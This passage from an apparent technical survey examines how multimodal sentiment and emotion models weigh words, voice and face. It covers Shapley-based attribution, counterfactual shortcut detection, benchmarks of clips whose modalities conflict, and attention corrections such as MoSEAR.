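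People may not need many interactions between modalities either. Wörtwein and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate 100 IEMOCAP clips from the transcript, the silent video, a muffled voice or the full recording. A weighted sum of the three single-modality ratings explained 85% of the variation in the ratings of full clips, for both pleasantness and excitement. This result is close to the pattern in UMEME's mismatched faces and voices. A largely additive sentiment classifier therefore isn't necessarily bad.

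### Dividing the score into shares

EMAP doesn't show which modality matters more, but Shapley values can. They come from game theory, where they divide a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the modalities, and a modality's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, taken over every order in which the modalities could be added.

In the example, the text adds 3.5 if it comes first and 2.8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.15. The audio adds 1.0 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.65. The two values sum to 3.8, the difference between the first and last rows of the table. The text's share is 83% and the audio's is 17%.

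MM-SHAP, from Parcalabescu and Frank, estimates Shapley values for individual words and image patches by masking different combinations of them. It then adds up the absolute values within each modality to get that modality's share of the total. The result doesn't depend on whether the model was right. A single figure for LXMERT would hide how much its use of text varied across tasks and inputs. Its text share was 51.5% when it answered questions about pictures. When it judged whether a caption matched a picture, the share was 35.5% for matching captions and 62.8% for mismatched ones.

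MM-SHAP's use of absolute values is a weakness. If one word raises the score by 2 and another lowers it by 2, their net effect is zero, but MM-SHAP counts a contribution of 4. Many small, irrelevant effects can add up in the same way.

Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, introduced InterSHAP, which treats each modality as a unit and separates interactions from individual effects. For the invented clip, the interaction share is

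0.7 / (3.5 + 1.0 + 0.7) = 13.5%

With three modalities, the measure averages each pair's interaction over cases with and without the third. Wenderoth and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data for which they knew the correct rule. It gave 0% when one modality was enough and 99.7% when the answer required both. For neural networks trained on the same tasks, it gave 0.2% and 98.0%.

Other results are harder to interpret. The interaction share was 38.6% when both modalities held the same information and 57.8% on random data, where the network could do no better than chance, so a high share can come from a model that has learned nothing useful. The whole-dataset version also averages interactions before taking absolute values, so if the voice raises the effect of words in half the clips and lowers it equally in the other half, the result is zero. A separate version calculates the share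 for each clip first.

*Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) used InterSHAP to evaluate a new training objective, which raised the interaction share from 5.78% to 7.32% on UR-FUNNY, a humour dataset. *MultiSHAP* (2025) refines the idea by measuring interactions between individual words and image patches, and *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) does so by adding uncertainty ranges to modality contributions.

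### Counterfactual Modality Attribution

*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), a method for classifiers that take an image and a text. CMA searches for a different kind of substitute, an edited version of the same input that changes the classifier's label.

Two diffusion models, generators trained to restore corrupted data, generate candidate edits. One alters the image, and the other replaces lines or sentences in the text. The search favours edits that make the original label less likely. The search needs the classifier's probabilities but not its weights or gradients.

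CMA accepts an edited input if the label changes and the new label persists through several rounds of adding noise to the image and reconstructing it. It keeps a limited number of accepted versions, favoring small edits. If no candidate passes, it uses the one that lowers the original label's score most and flags the search as unsuccessful.

The classifier then scores four combinations: the original pair, the original image with edited text, the edited image with original text, and the edited pair. The score is the log-odds of the original label, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. CMA averages each of the four scores over the edited versions it kept and calculates

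image effect = score(original image, edited text) − score(both edited)

text effect = score(edited image, original text) − score(both edited)

interaction = score(both original) − score(original image, edited text) − score(edited image, original text) + score(both edited)

The arithmetic is the same as in the four-score example, where the shares would be 67% for text, 19% for audio and 13% for the interaction. InterSHAP would give the same shares for a single clip if it used the same substitutes.

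CMA compares each input with a reference population, because a large image share isn't suspicious in itself. It represents an input by its three signed effects, puts them on a common scale, and measures the distance to the input's 25th-nearest neighbour in the population. A larger distance means a more unusual input. With 200 reference inputs and a review threshold of 0.10, CMA flags an input if at most 19 of the reference inputs are at least as unusual.

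Hasić and colleagues tested this on classifiers they had trained to use planted shortcuts. One dataset paired handwritten digits with short text records. In 2% of inputs, a small marker in the corner of the image indicated the digit 0, and in another 2%, a "Site:" line in the text revealed the label. The other dataset, OpenI, paired chest X-rays with reports, and a hospital marker on 6% of the images indicated "abnormal". The researchers tested only shortcut cases in which the classifier followed the planted cue against the other evidence.

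| Test inputs | Image share | Text share | Interaction share | Flagged for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no shortcut | 39.6% | 41.2% | 19.2% | 0% |
| Digits, marker in image | 74.9% | 15.2% | 10.0% | 100% |
| Digits, line in text | 8.0% | 72.9% | 19.1% | 73.8% |
| X-rays, no shortcut | 18.8% | 71.7% | 9.4% | 0% |
| X-rays, hospital marker | 77.7% | 15.7% | 6.6% | 100% |

The AUROC, the probability that a random shortcut case ranks as more unusual than a random clean one, was 0.987 for the digits and 1.000 for the X-rays. These results are excellent, but the samples were very small. Each group had at most 15 digit inputs or 10 X-rays, and fewer after the researchers excluded cases in which the classifier ignored the shortcut.

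InterSHAP did almost as well when Hasić and colleagues compared its results with the same reference populations, with AUROCs of 0.985 and 1.000. The generated edits therefore added little to detection, and their main benefit was to show where the shortcut was. The overlap between the edited region and the planted marker, as a fraction of their combined area, was 0.97 for the digits and 0.84 for the X-rays. The best overlaps from the other methods were 0.56 and 0.15. InterSHAP doesn't locate cues within a modality.

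Another test used one classifier that needed only the image and another that needed only the text. CMA and InterSHAP identified the right modality for all 100 inputs to each classifier. MM-SHAP did so for 97% of the text classifier's inputs but only 28% of the image classifier's, perhaps because it adds up many small absolute effects.

CMA can flag a shortcut as unusual only if it is rare. The reference populations contained only four examples of each shortcut, so the 25th-nearest neighbour of a shortcut case had to be a different kind of input. If 30 of the 200 reference inputs had used the same shortcut, all 25 neighbours could have come from that group, and the case would have looked typical. For example, if laughter followed a large share of the sarcastic clips in a training set, CMA could miss the shortcut. CMA could also miss a shortcut in a modality that already dominates, because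 the modality shares might barely change.

CMA's edits can still produce unfamiliar inputs, since an edited report may contradict the original X-ray beside it. The method also takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, so the 2,199 segments of CMU-MOSI would take between 27 and 43 hours. The experiments used only images and text, and applying CMA to sentiment clips would require a generator that can edit a voice or a moving face convincingly.

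### What the shares can and can't reveal

A large text share may be justified. When Hasić and colleagues applied CMA to a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on 47 dermatology cases, the average text share rose from 29.8% for the shortest case descriptions to 52.7% for the longest. The longer descriptions probably contain more useful evidence.

To judge whether a model relies too much on text, a developer needs to know how informative each modality is. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, controlled for this by choosing 27 objects and events, such as a barking dog, that people recognised about equally well from video, text or sound (93% to 95% of the time). They then replaced one modality with material about something else. Across ten models, accuracy fell by an average of 19.5 percentage points when they replaced the text, 6.1 when they replaced the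 video, and hardly at all when they replaced the sound. Differences in how informative the modalities are to people can't explain that gap, but the models may still find a written description easier to recognise than a bark.

A large interaction share doesn't prove that a model combines its inputs in the intended way. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions such as how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. In the training pictures, every red square was to the left of a blue circle, so the model could count red squares and ignore "left of". It scored 100% on similar pictures and 49% on a test set that broke the pattern. EMAP still attributed about 60% of the model's predictive power to interactions.

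Matching the words "red square" to red squares in a picture requires both inputs, so EMAP is right to detect an interaction here, although Belsare and colleagues treat this as a failure of EMAP. EMAP doesn't show whether the interactions it detects are the right ones. A sarcasm classifier that treats every mismatch between words and voice as sarcasm could also have a high interaction share, because detecting a mismatch requires both inputs.

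Shares also don't always show how a model would resolve a disagreement between modalities. Suppose one classifier gives a score of 1 if either the words or the voice sound positive, and another adds 0.5 for each positive cue. When both cues are positive, both classifiers score 1. Removing either cue leaves the first classifier's score at 1 but lowers the second's to 0.5, which suggests that the first uses neither cue. The Shapley shares for both classifiers are 50% text and 50% voice. But if the words are positive and the voice isn't, the first classifier still scores 1 and the second scores 0.5.

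## Testing sentiment classifiers on clips whose words mislead

To find out how a classifier resolves a disagreement between modalities, a developer has to test it on clips where the modalities disagree. For *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang and colleagues built MR-Bench, a benchmark of such clips. In one clip, a speaker says sarcastically that "there's no place I would rather be than here". In another, a child beams while announcing that grandpa has come to scold the child's father.

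The benchmark has two parts. MR-Bench-A sorts the test clips of existing datasets by whether their modalities agree, so that developers can score each group separately. MR-Bench-H contains 900 clips in which either the words or the face and gestures suggest the wrong answer.

### Sorting existing test clips

MR-Bench-A is built from all the test clips in CMU-MOSI, CMU-MOSEI, CH-SIMS and CH-SIMS v2.0. Each clip needs separate unimodal labels for its words, voice and face. The two Chinese datasets already include labels from human annotators. For the other two, Wang and colleagues trained small networks on one modality each and used their predictions as labels. A unimodal label counts as confident if it is at least 0.2 from neutral on the Chinese scale of −1 to 1, or at least 0.5 on the CMU scale of −3 to 3. Wang and colleagues exclude clips with a neutral overall label and sort the rest into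 agreeing cases; conflict cases, where the words are confidently wrong and the voice or face is confidently right; weak-modality conflicts, where the words are right and the voice or face is confidently wrong; and "other".

For example, a clip with an overall label of −0.6 is a conflict case if its words score 0.4 and its voice −0.8. If the words scored 0, the clip would go into "other", because neutral words don't point to the wrong answer.

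Wang and colleagues then tested their fusion model, built on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The table gives its average accuracy over three training runs.

| Dataset | Agreeing cases | Accuracy | Conflict cases | Accuracy | Accuracy on conflict cases without text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI | 187 | 94.7% | 36 | 22.2% | 63.0% |
| CMU-MOSEI | 1,669 | 97.8% | 20 | 16.7% | 86.7% |
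| CH-SIMS | 221 | 89.6% | 31 | 38.7% | 68.8% |
| CH-SIMS v2.0 | 457 | 93.7% | 73 | 59.4% | 83.1% |

The model classified 90–98% of the agreeing cases correctly, but only 17–59% of the conflict cases. With the text removed, the same model classified 63–87% of those conflict cases correctly, so it could detect sentiment from the voice and face. An unfamiliar placeholder for the missing text probably doesn't explain the change, because training had hidden random combinations of modalities.

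Removing the text lowered the model's accuracy on the whole CMU-MOSI test set from 80.2% to 53.9%, so the model isn't better without text in general. A model that ignores the words has an advantage on conflict cases because, by definition, the words in those clips suggest the wrong sentiment and the voice or face suggests the right one.

The CMU-MOSI figures are also less certain than those from CH-SIMS v2.0, the Chinese dataset. Wang and colleagues call their model-made conflict sets conservative, because a weak voice or face network has to be confidently right where a strong text network is confidently wrong. But a network that guesses is right about half the time, and the CMU-MOSI face network's predictions correlated at only 0.09 with the human ratings. Some of the 36 conflict cases may therefore be ordinary text-network mistakes that another network got right by chance. Given only the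 face, the fusion model classified 54.6% of these cases correctly, hardly better than chance. On CH-SIMS v2.0, where people supplied the unimodal labels, it classified 84.0% of the conflict cases correctly from the face alone.

Wang and colleagues also report a "shortcut error", the share of conflict cases in which the model predicts the sentiment of the words. With only two possible answers, this equals the error rate on those cases, because any wrong answer matches the words. A model that guessed at random would have a shortcut error of 50%.

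### Where the words take over inside the model

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vectors, or states, that represent the tokens. To see in which layers the words gain influence, Wang and colleagues compared the states of the model's four output tokens when it received the full clip with their states when it received only one modality.

The raw states are nearly identical whatever the clip contains, because the prompt and special tokens dominate them. The researchers therefore subtracted the states from an empty input, in which placeholders fill all three blocks. They define the reliance on modality j at a given layer as

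ρ_j = cos(h_full − h_empty, h_j − h_empty)

where each h is the average state of the four tokens at that layer. The cosine is 1 if the two differences point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

As an invented example, suppose a state has only two components. The empty input gives (10, 10), the full clip (11, 10.2), the text alone (12, 10) and the face alone (10, 11). The raw cosine between the full clip and either single modality is above 0.99. After subtracting the empty input's state, the full clip becomes (1, 0.2), the text (2, 0) and the face (0, 1), so reliance is 0.98 on text and 0.20 on the face.

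The real model's reliance on text averaged 0.49 to 0.63 over the first two thirds of its layers, depending on the dataset, and 0.68 to 0.81 over the last third. Its reliance on the face fell in the later layers. Without text, the model relied mostly on the voice, and on CMU-MOSI its reliance in the later layers was 0.93 on the voice and 0.38 on the face.

On three of the four datasets, the model relied on text about as much when the modalities conflicted as when they agreed, so its internal states barely reflected the conflict. The distance between its full-clip and text-only states separated conflicting clips from agreeing ones with an AUROC of only 0.53–0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The exception was CH-SIMS v2.0, which has the most conflict cases in its training set. Comparing the model's predictions from single modalities detected conflict much better, with an AUROC of up to 0.92.

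Wang and colleagues caution that the measure shows alignment, not causation. The last layers also prepare the sentiment score, so their states may align with the text-only states because both inputs lead to the same answer. In that case, the late rise in alignment would not explain the error. To test for a cause, researchers would have to change the states at a particular layer and see whether the answer changed.

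### Collecting clips that mislead

MR-Bench-H draws on the same four datasets and on MUStARD++, MELD and IEMOCAP. Wang and colleagues reduced 2,040 candidate clips to 900 in two rounds. The controls are clips with no misleading modality.

| Stage | Words mislead | Face or gesture misleads | Controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,474 | 380 | 186 | 2,040 |
| After screening by text models | 798 | 363 | 176 | 1,337 |
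| After human checks | 620 | 280 | left out | 900 |

They found most candidates by looking for unimodal labels that contradicted the overall label. For MUStARD++, they looked for clips in which the surface emotion was positive and the underlying one negative, or the reverse. For MELD and IEMOCAP, they used the fusion model's predictions from text alone.

Next, four language models classified the speaker's sentiment as positive or negative from each transcript. Wang and colleagues kept a candidate with misleading words only if at least three of the models were wrong, and a candidate with a misleading face only if at least three were right. They added this step because an earlier version of the set relied on the fusion model alone, and a stronger text model with 7 billion parameters correctly classified 45% of the English clips whose words were supposed to mislead.

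Finally, three annotators judged each clip's sentiment from the transcript, then the muted video, then the full clip. They also said which modality was decisive and whether the clip was ambiguous. A clip with misleading words stayed in the collection if most annotators misjudged the sentiment from the transcript but got it right from the full clip, named the voice, the face or a mixture as decisive, and did not find the clip ambiguous. For clips with misleading faces, most annotators had to misjudge the sentiment from the muted video. The annotators' agreement was 0.75 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

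MR-Bench-H kept only clips that a majority of annotators labeled correctly, so it can't provide a human score for comparison. All 176 MELD clips that passed the text-model filter also passed the human checks, compared with 71% of the misleading-word clips from other sources. This is surprising because MELD's clips come from a sitcom that often depends on context.

The two kinds of clip also come from different material. Of the 620 misleading-word clips, 510 are acted scenes from MUStARD++, MELD and IEMOCAP. None of the 280 misleading-face clips come from those datasets, and 238 of them come from the online videos in CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI. A model's scores on the two groups may therefore differ partly because acted dialogue differs from online reviews.

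### Adding a transcript to a muted video

Wang and colleagues tested eight models zero-shot, without training them on the task. Each model had to label the speaker's overall sentiment as positive or negative in one word. The models correctly classified between 5.5% and 32.7% of the misleading-word clips and between 89.6% and 99.3% of the misleading-face clips.

The 5.5% is the score of Qwen2.5-7B, which received only the transcript and had been one of the four screening models. The multimodal models scored between 13.2% and 32.7%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so these models systematically gave the answer that the words suggested.

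In a paired test, the same model is run on the same clip with and without one input. Three of the models take video but no sound, so Wang and colleagues could test them on the muted video alone and then with the transcript added.

| Model | Misleading words: muted video | With transcript | Misleading face: muted video | With transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 67.7% | 21.6% | 60.7% | 98.9% |
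| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 68.9% | 15.8% | 40.7% | 98.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.1% | 13.2% | 42.5% | 99.3% |

Adding the transcript lowered accuracy by 46 to 53 percentage points on misleading-word clips and raised it by 38 to 58 points on misleading-face clips. The video, question and correct answers were the same with and without the transcript, so the transcript must have caused the drop. A drop alone doesn't prove that a model gives the words too much weight, because any model that gives them some weight should do worse when the words mislead and better when the face does. But accuracy on misleading-word clips was 13–22% with the transcript, so there is little sign that the video still influenced the answer when the words contradicted it.

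The models' performance on muted video was modest, perhaps because they received only 16 frames per clip. A brief smirk or eye roll could fall between two frames.

Sound is harder to test this way because a soundtrack contains the words as well as the tone. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accepts both video and audio, correctly classified 53.9% of the misleading-word clips when they were muted but 28.7% when they had sound. The words could have caused that drop, as with the transcripts.

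### High scores without the voice or face

A high score on misleading-word clips does not necessarily show that a model uses the voice or face. Wang and colleagues tested this by reversing every answer from Qwen2.5-7B, the text-only model. The reversed answers were right on 94.4% of these clips, far above any real model's score.

This follows from how the researchers chose the clips. Each clip had to mislead at least three of the four text models, so at least 75% of the models' answers had to be wrong, and reversing them had to make at least 75% right, whatever the clips contained. On the misleading-face clips, whose sentiment had to be clear from the words, the reversed answers were right only 0.7% of the time.

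A classifier that always answers "negative" also does well, because negative is the correct label for 61.9% of the misleading-word clips and 83.6% of the misleading-face clips.

| Model or rule | Misleading words | Misleading face |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, transcript only | 5.5% | 99.3% |
| The same answers reversed | 94.4% | 0.7% |
| Always "negative" | 61.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B, sound only | 32.7% | 90.4% |
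| Fusion model, all modalities | 58.8% | 93.1% |

The fusion model seems far better than the zero-shot models here, but Wang and colleagues trained a version of it on each source dataset, so it could learn how common negative labels are in each one. On the MUStARD++ clips, which are all negative, it scored 88%, and its text-only version scored 83%. In IEMOCAP, the same scripted scenes recur across recording sessions, so the training data may have included some of the lines in the test clips. The fusion model correctly classified only about 25% of the 110 misleading-word clips from the four sentiment datasets.

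The other trained models scored between 52.7% and 63.0% on misleading-word clips. The highest score came from a version of CoVeR, the researchers' own training method, that also lets disagreeing modalities overrule the combined prediction. This version scored 84.8% on misleading-face clips. A model that always answered "negative" would score within about a point of it on both sets of clips, so these two scores aren't enough to tell whether it used its inputs.

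Researchers had met the same problem in visual question answering, where models answer questions about pictures. In the VQA-CP dataset, answers that are common in the training set are rare in the test set. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, picked answers at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to their frequency in training. Without using the pictures, this method got 83% of the yes/no questions right, more than any published method they compared. On held-out questions that resembled the training set, it got 55% right. They recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data.

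Selecting clips that models get wrong can also distort comparisons between models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language datasets with 18 models. On one dataset, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The rankings changed with the choice of filter, and scores fell most for models that shared a base with the filter. In MR-Bench-H, two of the four screening models belong to the Qwen family, as do several of the tested models and the base of the fusion model.

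Phang and colleagues also found that filtering favours examples on which annotators disagree. The human checks in MR-Bench-H should prevent much of this, but they can't restore the clips that the filter removed. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that such filters can eliminate coverage of skills that the filtering model already has. For instance, sarcasm that a text model can recognise from the wording won't appear among the misleading-word clips.

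### Reporting both kinds of clip and paired inputs

A developer needs both scores because a classifier that uses only the words can do well on one of them. If such a classifier follows the words' apparent sentiment on a fraction q of clips and gives the opposite answer on the rest, its accuracy is 1 − q on misleading-word clips, where the words are always wrong, and q on misleading-face clips, where they are always right. The average is 50% for every value of q. Qwen2.5-7B averages 52% and its reversed answers average 48%, so neither does well on this measure.

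Always answering "negative" gives an average accuracy of 73%, close to the fusion model's 76%, so the average doesn't expose a model that gives a constant answer. If each group had equal numbers of positive and negative labels, a constant answer would score 50%. When the labels aren't balanced, a developer can run each clip with and without its transcript, because a constant answer will be the same both times.

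Wang and colleagues first found the misleading-word clips that the fusion model classified correctly from the voice and face alone. Adding the text made 32.2% of those answers wrong. With CoVeR, the figure was 30.1%, a difference of roughly ten clips. This rate measures how often the words override a correct reading more directly than overall accuracy does. It should be reported with the number of errors that the text corrects, because otherwise a model that ignored the words would get the best possible result.

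Both halves of a paired test must use the same model, as Jing and Laban (2026) showed in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*. They rated the emotion in the words and in the voice on the same three scales and measured mismatch as the distance between the two sets of ratings. When OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 received both text and sound, each standard deviation of extra mismatch raised the odds of an error by 15–25% on three datasets.

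They then gave the model transcripts alone. On eNTERFACE'05, a set of scripted emotional sentences, the odds of an error now fell by 22% with greater mismatch. When they gave the same transcripts to gpt-5.2, a different OpenAI model with similar accuracy, the odds rose by 12%, but this could not be distinguished from no effect. Comparing gpt-5.2 on the text with gpt-audio-1.5 on the combined input would have confused a difference between models with the effect of adding sound.

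On CMU-MOSEI, mismatch predicted gpt-audio-1.5's errors about equally well with and without sound. The voice can't have confused the model when there was no sound, so some clips with a mismatch must be hard for other reasons. Comparing conflict cases with agreeing cases would lead researchers to attribute these errors to the conflict, a mistake that a paired test on the same clips avoids.

A model could do well on clips with misleading words by relying on the face, so paired inputs still don't show whether it combines words and delivery. In *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) found this problem in benchmarks that ask questions about pictures. Many benchmarks that aimed to prevent models from answering from the text alone had made it easier to answer from the picture alone. Only four of the 23 they examined mainly required both text and picture.

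Some of those four include two questions about the same picture, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no, so a model that uses only the picture will get one of them wrong. A sentiment test could similarly include recordings of the same sentence in a happy and an angry voice, as UMEME does, and of different sentences with the same delivery. MR-Bench-H has no such pairs.

### The 2024 test of inconsistent data

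Wang and Wu had already compared models on conflicting and consistent clips in 2024. For their test set, DiffEmo, they hand-picked 173 clips with severe contradictions from CH-SIMS v2.0 and added 173 consistent clips from the same collection. They trained 11 fusion models on 2,722 other clips, 488 of them conflicting.

Every model was less accurate on conflicting clips, scoring 62–68% compared with 75–89% on consistent clips. A simple model that joins the features early had the highest score on conflicting clips, 67.6%, but its lead over the next few models was no larger than the variation in its own scores. MulT, a more complex model that the paper describes as relatively steady, had the largest drop, from 89.1% to 65.6%.

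These scores look much better than the fusion model's 17–59% on MR-Bench-A, but the tests measure different things. Wang and Wu included conflicts between any two modalities, so in some of their clips the words convey the correct sentiment and the face misleads. A model that always relied on the words would still classify those clips correctly. Therefore, 65% accuracy doesn't show which modality a model relied on, and the comparison had no paired inputs that could show it.

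They also tested Video-LLaMA, an early multimodal large language model, with four solved examples in each prompt. It was right on 43.4% of conflicting clips when the examples were also conflicting, and on 52.1% of consistent clips when the examples were also consistent. When it received conflicting examples before consistent clips, it scored 43.3%, almost the same as on conflicting clips. The examples, rather than conflict in the clips being classified, may therefore explain the whole difference.

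The severity of the conflicts also affects scores. A fusion model that Yu and colleagues developed in 2026 scored 72.4% on 308 mild conflicts in the original CH-SIMS and 50.3% on 149 severe ones. The same model could therefore score quite differently on two benchmarks that mix mild and severe conflicts in different proportions.

### Small samples and small models

MR-Bench-A has few conflict cases, so its results are imprecise. The fusion model solved about three of the 20 from CMU-MOSEI, and the 95% confidence interval for three out of 20 runs from 5% to 36%. MR-Bench-H has 620 misleading-word clips, so its intervals extend at most about four percentage points either way.

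Sample size matters most for the claim that larger models don't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues built the fusion model on five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and tested each version on CH-SIMS. Accuracy on conflict cases ranged from 35.5% to 46.8% with no consistent trend, falling with size in one model family and rising in another. But the CH-SIMS test set has only 31 conflict cases, so the highest and lowest accuracies differ by three or four clips.

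The zero-shot comparison has more clips but only two model sizes. Qwen2.5-Omni correctly classified 160 of the 620 clips with misleading words at 3 billion parameters and 178 at 7 billion. The confidence intervals overlap, and even if the gain is real, it is small. All the zero-shot models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger commercial models.

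*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) found that a larger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also relied on words when the voice contradicted them. In *EmoMM*, by contrast, the newer Gemini 3 Pro had to choose among five levels of sentiment and scored 59.9% on clips whose modalities agreed and 56.2% on clips whose modalities conflicted. This 3.7-point drop might suggest that a more capable model handles conflict well.

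The design of the test is a more likely explanation. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which was correct on only 28.7% of MR-Bench-H's misleading-word clips, lost just 5.6 points in *EmoMM*, from 52.1% to 46.5%. *EmoMM* counts a clip as conflicting if any modality contradicts the overall label, and it did not select clips that text models misread, so the words can still be right in many of its conflicting clips. Gemini 3 Pro's small loss could therefore reflect either good use of the face and voice or a strong preference for the words. Wang and colleagues did not include the model in their paired tests.

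## Which modality multimodal large language models follow, and why

On MR-Bench, multimodal large language models mostly gave the answer that the words suggested. In another test, such models seemed to follow the voice rather than the face. These results conflict less than they appear to, because "audio" means only the tone of voice in some tests and the whole soundtrack, including the words, in others.

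### Voice against face

In *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning*, Han, Zhu and colleagues introduce CA-MER, a benchmark of 1,500 film and television clips from MER2023. In 500 clips, the face shows the correct emotion and the voice suggests a different one. In another 500, the reverse is true, and in the last 500, the face and voice agree.

Models produced most of the labels. OpenAI's GPT-4o described the emotion in up to eight frames of each clip, and a version that accepts sound described the emotion in the soundtrack. GPT-4o then reduced each description to one of nine emotions. A version of Emotion-LLaMA, a 2024 language model adapted for emotion recognition, labelled the whole clip. Three annotators checked all the labels, and a majority vote decided the correct answer.

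The tested models explain their answers in free text, so another language model extracts the emotion words and merges synonyms. "Accuracy" here is what is usually called precision, the share of the emotions a model named that were correct. Recall is the share of the correct emotions that the model named.

| Model | Accuracy, face right | Accuracy, voice right | Recall, face right | Recall, voice right |
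|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion-LLaMA | 47.66% | 59.94% | 51.45% | 51.63% |
| VITA-1.5 | 49.36% | 57.51% | 46.60% | 48.15% |
| SALMONN (no video) | 29.37% | 53.35% | 22.56% | 34.19% |
| Chat-UniVi (no sound) | 43.43% | 42.28% | 42.42% | 36.31% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 (no sound) | 40.71% | 41.08% | 42.01% | 41.01% |

Han and colleagues conclude from the 12-point gap in Emotion-LLaMA's accuracy that it relies too much on audio. But its recall is almost the same in both sets. It named the correct emotion about as often when only the face showed it, though it also named more wrong ones. Perhaps it often gave the voice's emotion alongside the face's, which would be a milder fault than ignoring the face.

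The faces may also be harder to read than the voices. A model without sound should be much more accurate when the face is right, but the two models without sound are about equally accurate across the sets. If models get little information from these faces, they will do worse on the face-right clips even without a bias toward audio.

Another problem is that Emotion-LLaMA's whole-clip label is part of the majority in each of the three sets, so it counts as the correct answer unless an annotator changed it. The version that Han and colleagues tested was trained differently and was often wrong, so it was not simply repeating its own labels. But the labelling model's bias could still affect how the clips are sorted. Suppose a speaker is sad and looks sad but sounds neutral. If the labelling model follows the voice, the clip goes into the voice-right set with "neutral" as the correct answer, and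 a tested model that also follows the voice is marked correct.

The annotators should have caught some of these mistakes, but people who check a proposed label may accept one they would not have chosen. VITA-1.5 was not used in the labelling and has an 8-point gap in accuracy, which suggests that the gap is not specific to Emotion-LLaMA, although VITA-1.5 was scored against the same labels. New labels from people who had not seen any model's answer would show how much of the gap is real.

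### One audio token against 256 video tokens

Han and colleagues attribute the preference to the number of tokens each modality gets. Emotion-LLaMA represents the picture with 256 tokens and the sound with one. For an eight-second clip, VITA-1.5 uses 2,048 tokens for the picture and 93 for the sound.

When a language model generates a word, each layer assigns attention weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much each of them contributes. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, and the weights in each head add up to 1. Han and colleagues took the first emotion word in each answer and calculated the attention it gave to each modality:

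attention to video = average over heads of (sum of the weights on all video tokens)

In the middle layers of Emotion-LLaMA, the audio token received more attention than all the video tokens together. Its weight was above 0.15, while the highest weight on any video token was about 0.001. These figures cover only clips where the face showed the correct emotion but the model answered wrongly. Without the same figures for clips it got right, they don't show that attention to the audio caused the errors.

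Han and colleagues found stronger evidence by training versions of the model with 1, 50, 100, 200 or 256 copies of the audio token. The copies add no information, but with more of them the model did better on face-right clips and worse on voice-right clips. At 256 copies, equal to the number of video tokens, its preference reversed, and it did better on face-right clips than on voice-right ones. Results hardly changed on clips where face and voice agreed.

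It is odd that more audio tokens should make a model follow the audio less. If a head gives one audio token a weight of 0.15 and everything else 0.85, then adding 255 identical copies, with no other change, would raise the audio's total share to

(256 × 0.15) / (256 × 0.15 + 0.85) ≈ 98%

The effect must therefore come from training, which more than cancelled this increase. Han and colleagues suggest that models favour audio because it is compact, while useful visual evidence is spread over many noisy tokens. This explanation fits the general tendency of joint training to exploit whatever is easiest to learn. The experiment shows that the number of tokens changes which modality this model learns to follow, but it doesn't test the explanation directly.

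### Moving attention from the voice to the face

The correction that Han and colleagues propose, MoSEAR, has two parts. The first adds small trainable modules, called experts, to a frozen language model. One expert processes video tokens, another processes audio and text tokens, and a third processes everything. For each clip, the video expert gets the weight

λ = 1/2 + ε tanh(f(v, n))

where v and n are the averages of the video and non-video tokens and f is a small network. The audio-and-text expert gets 1 − λ. With ε at 0.1, which worked best, both weights stay between 0.4 and 0.6.

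The second part moves attention while the model generates its answer. For each layer, it divides the total attention to audio by the total attention to video to get a ratio, c. If c is above 1, it corrects the heads whose own ratio is higher than c. In a head that gives S_A to audio and S_V to video, it moves

Δ = (S_A − c S_V) / (1 + c)

from audio to video. If c is 2 and a head gives 0.40 to audio and 0.10 to video, then Δ is about 0.07. The head ends up with 0.33 and 0.17, which matches the layer's ratio.

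Han and colleagues compared this with PAI, an earlier method that increases attention to visual tokens in every head. The scores below are averages of accuracy and recall.

| Model | Face right | Voice right | Both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion-LLaMA | 49.56 | 55.78 | 61.52 |
| Emotion-LLaMA with PAI | 52.08 | 54.02 | 60.57 |
| Emotion-LLaMA with targeted shift | 52.28 | 56.14 | 62.11 |
| Experts only | 53.93 | 59.55 | 66.55 |
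| Experts with PAI | 56.82 | 56.11 | 66.11 |
| Experts with targeted shift (MoSEAR) | 56.35 | 60.30 | 66.77 |

PAI helps when the face shows the correct emotion and hurts when the voice does, as expected of a method that favours video in every clip. The targeted shift avoids this loss. But most of MoSEAR's gain over Emotion-LLaMA comes from the experts and their training, which helped most on the agreeing clips. MoSEAR therefore seems mainly to improve emotion recognition in general, and only secondarily the handling of conflicts.

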